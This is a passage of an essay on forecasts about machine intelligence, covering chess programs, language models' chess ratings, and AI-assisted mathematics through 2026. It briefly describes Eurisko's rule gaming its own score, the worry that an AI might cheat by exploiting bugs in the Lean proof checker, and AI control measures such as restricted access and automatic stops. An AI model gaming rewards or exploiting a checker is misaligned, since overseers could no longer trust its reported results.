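Lighthill also expected AI to split into specialities. The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that AI was never a single technology, and that giving chess programs and protein-structure predictors the same name makes them look like one. This is a good reason not to treat the combined successes of separate programs as general intelligence. The argument is weaker for language models, since one model can translate, write code and answer bar exam questions.

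### Hands are harder than proofs

Sceptics have also long raised Moravec's point that seeing and moving are harder for machines than abstract reasoning. In 1973 Lighthill reported that engineers were struggling to give a robot even the eye-hand coordination that an octopus can learn. McCarthy pointed out that automatic landing systems worked because they had radio signals and a clear runway. He wrote that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it would need AI, and that driving a car in an uncontrolled environment would be harder still.

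Moravec observed that it is easier to make computers reason than to give them a small child's perception and mobility. He expected machines to match humans at both eventually, but a doubter can use his observation to argue that they will master mathematics and still be unable to do much of the world's work. Besides driving, for example, lorry drivers secure loads, inspect and repair the vehicle, and deal with customers, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, citing Karen Levy's research.

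By 2026 the contrast holds better for physical manipulation than for perception. Machines recognise speech and handwriting, and Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers through several American cities with nobody at the wheel. But driverless cars took over two decades to develop, while AlphaZero needed a few hours to master chess. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety. Both systems improved by practising, but a car that practises in traffic can kill someone, so developers could expand each round only a little. If they are right, driverless cars progressed slowly more because mistakes on the road are dangerous than because perception is difficult.

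Laundry helps to separate the two explanations, because a robot that drops a shirt harms nobody. In November 2026 the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that within a year AI would control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). The fact that this was still a prediction suggests that handling objects is hard for machines even when mistakes do little harm.

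Manual work may not stay hard for machines. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, suggests paying people to record themselves doing a task and training machines on the recordings. Companies could then buy manual skill, although nobody knows how many recordings it would take. Narayanan calls Moravec's paradox "neither true nor useful" in a January 2026 essay listed in *At a glance* (Narayanan and Kapoor). Affordable robots that did varied manual work in unfamiliar buildings would disprove the doubter's version of the paradox.

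### Decisions that machines should not make

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected on moral grounds. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give machines certain decisions, including a judge's, even if machines could make them.

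Better machines can't refute Weizenbaum's claim that there are things computers shouldn't do, because he granted for the sake of argument that they could do them. The claim also doesn't predict that computers won't be used this way, since people often do what they shouldn't. The way to test it is to identify the reasons behind it and examine cases where some of those reasons apply and others don't.

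Suppose a court could use a machine that is exactly as accurate as its judges. Many people would still object, because they think a court owes a convicted person an explanation from someone who can answer for the decision. Now suppose the judges wrongly imprison one defendant in 20 and the machine one in 1,000. Keeping the judges would put 49 more innocent people in prison for every 1,000 defendants, and an innocent defendant could reasonably ask for the machine. Weizenbaum's principle seems right when the machine's advantage is small, but very hard to defend when the advantage is large. It is even weaker for medical diagnosis, where most patients mainly want the right answer.

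Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in charge, but they warn that when a machine advises and a person has to approve every decision, the person tends to become a rubber stamp. Institutions began delegating judgements about individuals long before they had machines anyone would call intelligent. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in such decisions, including criminal sentencing risk and child maltreatment, and most used techniques that were decades old.

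Evidence can count for or against the factual parts of Weizenbaum's case. If patients of a machine therapist recovered as well as other patients and felt just as respected, he would have to object to automated therapy for some reason other than harm to patients.

### Performing without understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the reply the rules specify, and passes it back. The replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

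A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and still not understand Chinese. The dispute has continued through several generations of AI. In December 2026 the political scientist Yascha Mounk and the writer Andy Masley discussed whether language models genuinely understand, in *Andy Masley on Why Data Centers Aren't the Real AI Problem* (Mounk, 2026).

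Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't conflict with the forecasts of Simon, Moravec and Solomonoff, because they were predicting what machines would do and he starts by supposing that the machine performs perfectly. A proof is valid whether or not the program that found it understood anything. The argument from Gödel's theorem would, if it worked, limit what machines could prove, but Searle's gives forecasters no reason to change their dates. Because his argument already grants perfect performance, no test score can count against it. His opponents need a convincing account of understanding that shows why the right program would be enough to produce it.

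Understanding may still matter to Weizenbaum's question. Someone could reasonably refuse to confide in a therapist that understands nothing, however good its replies.

### AI as normal technology

"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, is the fullest current alternative to the forecasts of rapid takeover. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. They call it "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything.

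"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes inventing a method from turning it into useful products, and both from the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. Its main example is electricity, which hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

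The authors expect even slower progress where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. The tool did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly identifying cases that doctors had already noticed.

They also think people confuse having access to AI with using it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they add that almost a year after ChatGPT got its "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users were using them on any given day. These figures predate the far more capable systems of 2026. They are decent evidence that people are slow to change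 their habits, but not of how far AI has spread by now.

The other half of their case is that ability is different from power, which they define as being able to change one's environment. A very capable system can have little power if people restrict what it can reach. Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep AI systems from gaining power, using methods from engineering and computer security such as giving a program access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it crosses a limit. Many people who worry about superintelligence concentrate instead on giving systems good aims, because they assume capable systems will gain power whatever anyone does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI what to do and checking on it.

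A LessWrong post, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that a gradual impact doesn't make a technology normal. This seems right, since a slow change can still have an unprecedented result. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, because they decline to predict what happens after the period they describe.

A more serious objection is that machines might do the overseeing too. theahura sees no reason why AI couldn't manage other AIs. In a July 2026 interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan himself said AI would do any task people can specify precisely enough. He thought people would keep the tasks nobody has specified, including working out what to do next, because leaving those to AI would expose them to "unknown unknowns". But this depends on what people choose to hand over, and they might choose differently. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective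 Altruism Forum, asks what would be left for human brains if even a chief executive's decisions went mostly to machines.

The case is weakest where it relies on the market. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. That works as long as the mistakes are expensive, but if AI systems became more reliable than the people checking them, the same forces would favour removing the checkers. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where the pressure to keep up with a rival may be strongest.

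They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI clearly did better at either, that would undermine their view that few real tasks are like chess, although they admit they haven't settled how large a margin should count. Their claim about speed would fail if AI went from a few per cent of working hours to most of them within several years. Their claim about power would be in doubt if companies that let AI make major decisions unsupervised kept outperforming those that didn't.

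They never predicted that capabilities would stall, so in their view a laboratory breakthrough doesn't count as evidence against them. This is consistent, but the decisive evidence would arrive late. By the time statistics on AI use showed they were wrong about the speed of adoption, much of the time they had promised for adapting would be gone.

They concede one exception in a footnote to the guide, saying they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves research feedback, which they call recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, likewise defends the framework "unless and until" something of that kind breaks the pattern. Even then, he doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. A machine that redesigned itself overnight would still have to wait for experiments, regulators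 and customers. Neither Narayanan nor Solomonoff offers a way to calculate how much machines could shorten those delays.

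## Chess: the first field to fall, and what it did not show

Chess was on both lists of predictions, Simon and Newell's for 1967 and Shannon's for 2001, and AI researchers were interested in more than the game itself. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon noted that people generally believe skilful play requires thinking, so a program that played well would force us either to accept that machines can think or to narrow what we mean by "thinking". Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour.

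They had a reason for this. A player typically has about 35 legal moves to choose from, so there are about 1.8 billion ways for the two sides to play three moves each. Strong players consider only a handful, because they can tell which moves are worth considering. If a machine also needed that kind of judgement to play well, and if it carried over to other problems, a champion chess program would be most of the way to general-purpose reasoning.

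The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter drew that conclusion in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone, and that any program that could would have general intelligence and might turn down a game with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalled that this had seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979. By then the best programs were already getting stronger without much judgement.

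### How a chess program chooses a move

A traditional chess program builds a tree of possibilities by listing the legal moves in the current position, then the replies to each, and so on. Programmers measure the depth of the tree in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. No computer can follow the tree to the end of the game, so the program stops after a certain number of plies and scores the positions it has reached. A simple scoring rule counts a pawn as 1, a knight as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, with small adjustments for things like an exposed king.

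The program then works backwards. It assumes White picks the move with the highest score on White's turns, and Black picks the move with the lowest on Black's. This gives each of White's current moves the score White can count on if both sides play well, as far ahead as the program has searched.

The program can skip most of the tree. Suppose it is comparing a knight move with a bishop move for White. It has found that the knight move leaves White a pawn ahead whatever Black does. It starts on the bishop move and finds that one of Black's replies wins the white queen. It can drop the bishop move without checking Black's other replies, because this one already makes it worse than the knight move. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, always gives the same result as searching the whole tree. According to *A Short History of Computer Chess*, pruning cuts the number of positions to roughly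 its square root, so a six-ply search needs about 43,000 positions instead of 1.8 billion. Each further ply multiplies the work by five or six instead of 35.

Programmers disagreed about how to use the computer's time. The Computer History Museum, in *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, describes one camp that wanted programs to recognise patterns and form strategies as people do, and another that wanted to search everything to a given depth as fast as possible. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories took the second approach and in 1977 built Belle, a computer that could only play chess. By 1980 its special circuits could examine 160,000 positions a second.

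### What another ply is worth

Chess players already had a good way to measure progress. The rating system devised by Arpad Elo, a physicist, turns the gap between two players' ratings into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. If a player is D points ahead, the expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a 200-point lead, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points in 100 games. With a 400-point lead, the stronger player should score about 91. Players who do better than the formula predicts gain rating points, and those who do worse lose them.

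In the late 1970s Thompson used Belle to find out how much rating a deeper search would buy. He first played it against a copy of itself that looked one ply further ahead, in matches of 20 games. He then ran a larger experiment in which versions searching between four and nine plies all played one another:

| Plies | Rating | Gain from the last ply |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,235 | |
| 5 | 1,570 | 335 |
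| 6 | 1,826 | 256 |
| 7 | 2,031 | 205 |
| 8 | 2,208 | 177 |
| 9 | 2,328 | 120 |

An ordinary club player is rated about 1,500, an American master 2,200, and the world champion in the early 1980s was rated about 2,700. Monty Newborn, another chess programmer, had suggested that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 points. If each ply takes 5.5 times as much work, that comes to about 250 points a ply, which is roughly right for the shallow searches in Thompson's table but too high for the deep ones. The experiment may exaggerate the gains from deeper search, because a program playing its own shallower copy searches everything its opponent does and a bit further, while human opponents make different mistakes.

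Even so, a forecaster in 1983 could have used these numbers to predict when a machine would beat the world champion. Belle was by then at about master level, some 500 points below the champion. At Newborn's rate, closing that gap would take five doublings in speed. Moravec put the doubling time for computers in the 1980s at 18 months, which gives a date around 1991. The last row of the table gives a later date. A gain of 120 points for 5.5 times the speed is only about 49 points per doubling, so the machine would need ten doublings and would arrive around 1998. If the gains kept shrinking, it would take longer still.

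The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel of experts at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player.

### From Levy's bet to Deep Blue

In 1968 the Scottish international master David Levy bet McCarthy and other AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the strongest program of the day 3½ to 1½.

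Two years later the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a prize with three levels, alongside a separate one for mathematics. According to Chess Programming Wiki, Thompson and Condon won $5,000 for the first machine to reach master level, which most histories date to 1983 and some to 1982. The next award, $10,000, went to students at Carnegie Mellon University for Deep Thought. Within two weeks, Time magazine reported, Deep Thought won a championship in Florida, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen and tied for first place in California with Tony Miles, a former British champion. It was less than a year old. In 1989 it also beat Levy, 4–0.

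IBM then hired members of the team to build a successor, Deep Blue, which could score up to 330 million positions a second, according to The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013). Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. In May 1997 it won the rematch by 3½ to 2½, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion in a match. In the last game, Kasparov fell into a trap and resigned after barely an hour (Peterson, 1997). Deep Blue's builders, Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, shared the $100,000 top prize.

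Six games are too few to prove much about who was stronger. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of only about 58 Elo points, and if Kasparov had drawn the last game, the match would have been tied. But later programs were soon clearly stronger than the best human players.

### Why this forecast worked and Simon's didn't

Deep Blue was about 2,000 times as fast as Belle, a gain of 11 doublings in 14 years. That is close to what the pessimistic reading of Thompson's table required, although the champion's rating had meanwhile risen to about 2,800. IBM also had grandmasters help improve how Deep Blue scored positions, so the match isn't a pure test of the trend.

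Simon and Newell had no such trend to use in 1957. The Elo system didn't exist yet, and very few chess programs had ever run. One of them, on the MANIAC I computer at Los Alamos, took 12 minutes to look four plies ahead on a six-by-six board with no bishops, according to the history *Computers and Chess*. If computers had doubled in speed every two years from then on, they would have been 32 times as fast by 1967, enough to look two plies further ahead. A six-ply version of Belle had a rating of about 1,800, so even on this generous calculation, Simon and Newell's predicted champion would have been a good club player, about 800 points too weak to be champion.

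They were presumably counting on better heuristics to make up for slow machines. Nobody can predict when people will have good ideas, whereas faster chips arrived fairly regularly and Thompson had measured how much speed improved play. It also helped that chess, unlike most fields, had a scale running from beginners to the world champion, so everyone could see how far there was to go. Moravec's forecast of human-level machines relied on the same growth in computing power, but he had no table like Thompson's for converting speed into general ability. His method's success at chess therefore supports it only for problems where people already have a program that gets better when it runs faster.

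### What Deep Blue could not do

Deep Blue could not play draughts or talk about poetry. Its victory refuted Hofstadter's guess and the argument that had made chess seem important. Newell, Simon and Hofstadter assumed that a machine would have to play well for the same reasons that people do. In a person, brilliant chess is at least some evidence of a good memory and an ability to plan. Deep Blue played well by searching through possible moves, so its chess was not evidence of whether it could do anything else.

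In Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter grants that Deep Blue plays very good chess but asks, "so what?", because he thinks we learn nothing from it about how Kasparov understands a chessboard. This objection is fair if the aim is to understand human thought. But Kasparov still lost, and people in other fields could also lose to machines that work nothing like they do.

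AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, came closer to the selective judgement that the early researchers had in mind. Its neural network took in a position and produced an estimate of who was winning and a list of the moves most worth examining. A tree search then explored mainly those moves. AlphaZero played itself repeatedly, and after each game DeepMind's training program adjusted the network so that its estimates moved towards the actual result and its suggested moves towards those the search had favoured. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better games for further training.

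AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, against some 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program. Yet it won their first match, of 100 games, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That score, 64 points out of 100, corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo rating points. Critics complained that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a fairer match of 1,000 games in 2018, with 155 wins and 6 losses.

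The same method learned Go and shogi (Japanese chess), which makes it far more general than Deep Blue's. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that played chess could not play Go. The method also needs exact rules, a clear result and millions of practice games, which court cases and company mergers don't have. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, is based on AlphaZero's approach, but Stockfish took its neural network from computer shogi. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) therefore overstates the case when it credits AlphaZero as the basis of all modern chess engines.

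For some years after 1997, the best chess came from people and computers working together. Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine, and in 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament in which grandmasters also had engines. People could help because engines still misjudged certain positions, and a careful team could notice when two engines disagreed. As engines improved, they made fewer mistakes, and a human who overruled them was increasingly likely to be wrong. In correspondence chess, whose rules allow computers, leading players now draw nearly every game. The declining value of human input in chess is a small example of the weakness in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the market will keep people in charge.

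### Language models at the board

General-purpose language models are the closest so far to the program Hofstadter imagined. They can discuss poetry, but they cannot beat everyone at chess.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard with models released up to November 2026, estimates ratings from games in which each model is given the position as text and chooses a move. The opponents are other models and engines of known strength. On the scale used in international tournaments, the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, is rated about 2,130, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 1,760 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 1,650. These estimates are rough, since Gemini had played only 13 games and Fable 11, but the gap to the best human players, who are rated above 2,800, is too large for that to matter. Gemini would be expected to score about one point in 60 games against them, and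 Stockfish is several hundred points stronger than they are.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The same model plays chess about as well as a decent club player, which suggests that skill at chess is not a good measure of general ability.

The models have improved a lot in a short time. In late 2025, *LLM CHESS* reported that only one of the models it covered, OpenAI's o3, played better than the average Chess.com user, who was rated 611. But chess ability hasn't risen steadily with the models' other abilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from September 2023, is rated 1,643 on the leaderboard's own scale, which runs higher than the tournament one. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scores between 378 and 523 depending on how long it reasons, and a program that plays random legal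 moves gets 400. Many games end because a model tries to make an illegal move, which human players rarely do once they know the rules.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that weaker models make most of their illegal moves late in the game, perhaps because they have memorised common openings and lose track of the board once the position is unfamiliar. A typical error was to leave the king in check.

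Models do better at finding a single move than at playing complete games. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains 100 new positions, each with one best move. Five human players each tried a sample of 20. The top two, rated 2,400 and 2,035, got 75 per cent right, while a player rated 2,265 got 50 per cent. No leading model had reached 40 per cent in December 2025, but by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 64 per cent, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The human sample was slightly harder than the full set, so the comparison slightly favours the model. In complete games, the same model is no better than an average club player. One likely reason is that a single blunder can lose a game. A player who avoids blunders on 97 per cent of moves has only about a 30 per cent chance of playing 40 moves without one.

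The design of language models doesn't seem to be what limits their chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama model, from Meta's open family of language models, that reached grandmaster strength, with an estimated rating of 2,630. It needed specialised training on chess games to do so.

Another approach is to attach a chess engine to a language model. In October 2026 three Princeton researchers released Queen, a small language model that plays chess and explains its moves. It contains a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero, which processes the board position and passes the result to the language model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports, from the researchers' paper, that the network alone is rated 2,987 and Queen as a whole 2,697. Without the network, the language model's rating fell to 514 and it lost all 32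 of its games. Queen can explain good chess in words, which Leela cannot, but nearly all of its playing strength comes from Leela's network.

Skill at one game is not a reliable guide to skill at another, either. In *Game Arena*, Gemini 3 Pro was the best of 11 language models at chess but lost money at two-player poker, finishing eighth of ten. GPT-5.2 won the most at poker and came fourth at chess. The models do seem to have some abilities that help in more than one game, since the two Gemini models that led at chess also led at Werewolf, a party game in which players lie about who they are and vote to eliminate one another.

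All these ratings measure what a model can do without outside help. A model that can run software could beat any human by starting Stockfish and copying its moves. That wouldn't satisfy Hofstadter, who was interested in what a mind needs to play well, but it would be good enough for Simon's prediction about machines doing "any work", because employers don't usually mind if a worker uses a computer.

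## Mathematics: from early discovery programs to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians prove theorems, invent concepts and decide which questions are worth asking. Chess players never have to do the last two, because the rules fix the goal. One of the best-known early programs in mathematics attempted those two tasks but not proof.

### Programs that looked for interesting ideas

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM for his Stanford doctorate, which he finished in 1976. AM started with about 115 simple concepts, mostly to do with sets, and around 250 rules of thumb for finding more. It kept a list of tasks to try next, such as looking for examples of a concept, and scored each one by adding up the reasons for doing it. It then worked on the task with the highest score.

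One of AM's rules was to loosen any concept that had very few examples. Two lists picked at random are almost never equal, so AM tried "the same length" in place of "equal", which is roughly the idea of a number. From there it reached multiplication and divisors. Another rule was to look at extreme cases, so it collected the numbers with very few divisors, including those with exactly two, which are the primes. AM rated a concept as more interesting if it had reached it by several routes, or if the examples shared a property that wasn't in the definition. It found that every number it tried broke down into primes in only one way, and that even numbers seemed to be sums of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture of 1742, but it had no way to prove that either pattern always holds.

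After that, AM found little of interest. Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984). AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by changing old ones slightly. Because Lisp is close to mathematics, a small change to a short program often produced another meaningful mathematical concept. As the programs got longer, small changes mostly produced nonsense. Some of AM's apparent creativity therefore came from Lenat's choice of language.

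Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its own rules. In 1981 it helped him win a space-battle game tournament, and he credited about 60 per cent of the win to himself and 40 per cent to the program. But one of its rules earned a high score by adding its own name to the list of rules that had led to valuable discoveries.

The Fredkin Prize for mathematics, announced in 1984, offered $100,000 for the first major mathematical discovery by a computer. The judges wanted distinguished work in which some of the pivotal ideas came from the program rather than its programmers.

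The first well-known success was more modest. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to derive all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Several good mathematicians tried and failed to answer the question. In 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that the three equations are enough, after searching for about eight days. McCune chose the problem, and EQP combined equations mechanically, with nothing like AM's rules for judging what was interesting.

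### Does Gödel's theorem set a limit?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that mathematics itself rules out a machine as good as a human mathematician, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules exact enough for a computer to apply. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

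1. For any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to write a sentence, G, that amounts to "this system cannot prove G".
2. The system cannot prove G, because a proof of G would lead to a contradiction.
3. People can see that G is true, since it states only that the system can't prove it.
4. People can therefore do something the system can't. This holds for every such system, so no computer running one is equivalent to a human mathematician.

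The problem is in the third step. People can see that G is true *if* the system is consistent, but the system can prove this conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, people have to know that the system is consistent. This may be easy for a small system, but Lucas and Penrose need it for a system that captures everything a human mathematician could establish. Mathematicians would have to know that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and they don't. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that it was inconsistent.

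Penrose replied that people can correct their mistakes, and that he meant the truths mathematicians would accept as unassailable after careful thought. But mathematicians have been wrong about what was unassailable. A computer that guesses, makes mistakes and corrects them isn't limited to the theorems of one consistent system either.

Even if the argument worked, it would show only that each machine cannot prove certain sentences, most of which nobody would otherwise care about. A machine could prove none of them and still prove every theorem mathematicians have ever wanted.

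### How a computer checks a proof

Formal systems have since become practical tools. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Checking it doesn't require knowing where it came from or why it works. In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

People used to write these proofs by hand. Hales (2026) estimates in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of his theorem, the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Volunteers have built Mathlib, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems in Lean that later proofs can use. In 2026 AI took over much of the writing. Anthropic's translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September, took 11 days and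 came to 13 million lines. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London wrote that Anthropic had beaten him to it. He had been formalising a more modern proof of the theorem.

People still have to check that the computer has proved the right statement. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks fine but is false. It states that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

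That mistake is easy to spot in two lines, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest definitions. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

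Once the statement has been read, Buzzard wants someone to run the code, check that it proves that exact statement, and make sure that it doesn't exploit a bug in the kernel. The last worry became more serious in 2026, when AI models got good at finding such bugs. An AI system under pressure to produce a proof might cheat, as Eurisko's rule did. Joachim Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try this unless somebody asked it to. Lean's developers nevertheless encouraged people to write independent checkers, and there are now 36. Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it will never accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. It has to assume something of the kind, because Gödel also showed that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency.

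### From May to October 2026

Until spring 2026, no language model had settled a famous problem. On 20 May, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the number grows only slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model found arrangements in which the number grows faster than he guessed.

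In August Claude made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function takes a point on a plane and returns a number, and the points where it returns zero determine how the primes are spread out. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros that matter lie on one vertical line, the critical line. If they do, a standard formula for counting primes is always very accurate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the formula would miss by no more than about 1.1 million.

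Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of the zeros are on the critical line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how an unreleased version of Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked it to "take a real stab" at the whole hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. Sumner asked it to try again, and it ran about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while he mostly sent encouragement such as "believe in yourself". Two copies developed the key ideas, and 30 others tried to find new ones but failed.

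The result combined recent work by four mathematicians with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians validated it, and Claude and another colleague produced a Lean version. Raising the percentage of zeros shown to be on the line doesn't lead gradually to a proof of the hypothesis, since a single zero off the line would refute it even if 99.99 per cent were on the line. Anthropic didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof. The company had encouraged Claude in a similar way when it disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another.

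The next result was on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could settle whether the equations allow the speed at some point in a smoothly moving fluid to increase without limit in a finite time. Real fluids are made of molecules and can't do this, so the answer has little direct effect on engineering.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that the equations do allow it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents, AI systems that each work through many steps towards a goal, found the proof in 88 hours, about a century of work for a single agent. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

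Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, both in Madrid, devised the strategy. They built a flow out of infinitely many layers, each of which behaves well by itself. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explains that the larger, slower movements make the smaller, faster ones grow exponentially, until the smaller ones take over and feed the next layer. The fluid also needs an outside push, and in the pair's version the combined push for all the layers was too jagged to count for the prize. The AI systems made the combined push smooth.

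Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem with several AI models. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI said that rumours about their work had prompted its own attempt, and Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from the pair's work with its models. On 20 November, he and Alpöge went further and showed, again with heavy use of AI, that a Navier-Stokes fluid can blow up without any external force.

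In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Quanta counted 377 results, and Buzzard counted 722 papers. The most important result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis because it keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could be, without putting them all on the line. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof needed only unexpected connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had expected it to need new ones.

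Three of the papers in the release had a sign error and have been retracted. On Xena, Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily have assumed so.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, the same day as the Navier-Stokes result, Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Shannon had wanted a program to prove the hypothesis by 2001. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times the size of Mathlib. It also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of similar functions.

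A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The volunteers had gone through Buzzard's questions. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, so there was no long list of new definitions to read. Dozens of people ran the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

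Alpöge did much more than Sumner had in August. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints parts of his announcement, in which he describes starting from a method that works for a simpler, related problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. The method depends on how many times a polynomial is zero at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a toy version of the problem and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real one. Claude then proposed a long chain of operations called theta lifts, each supplying a little of what was missing. For primes up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand links. Alpöge wrote that from then on Claude "far outpaced me".

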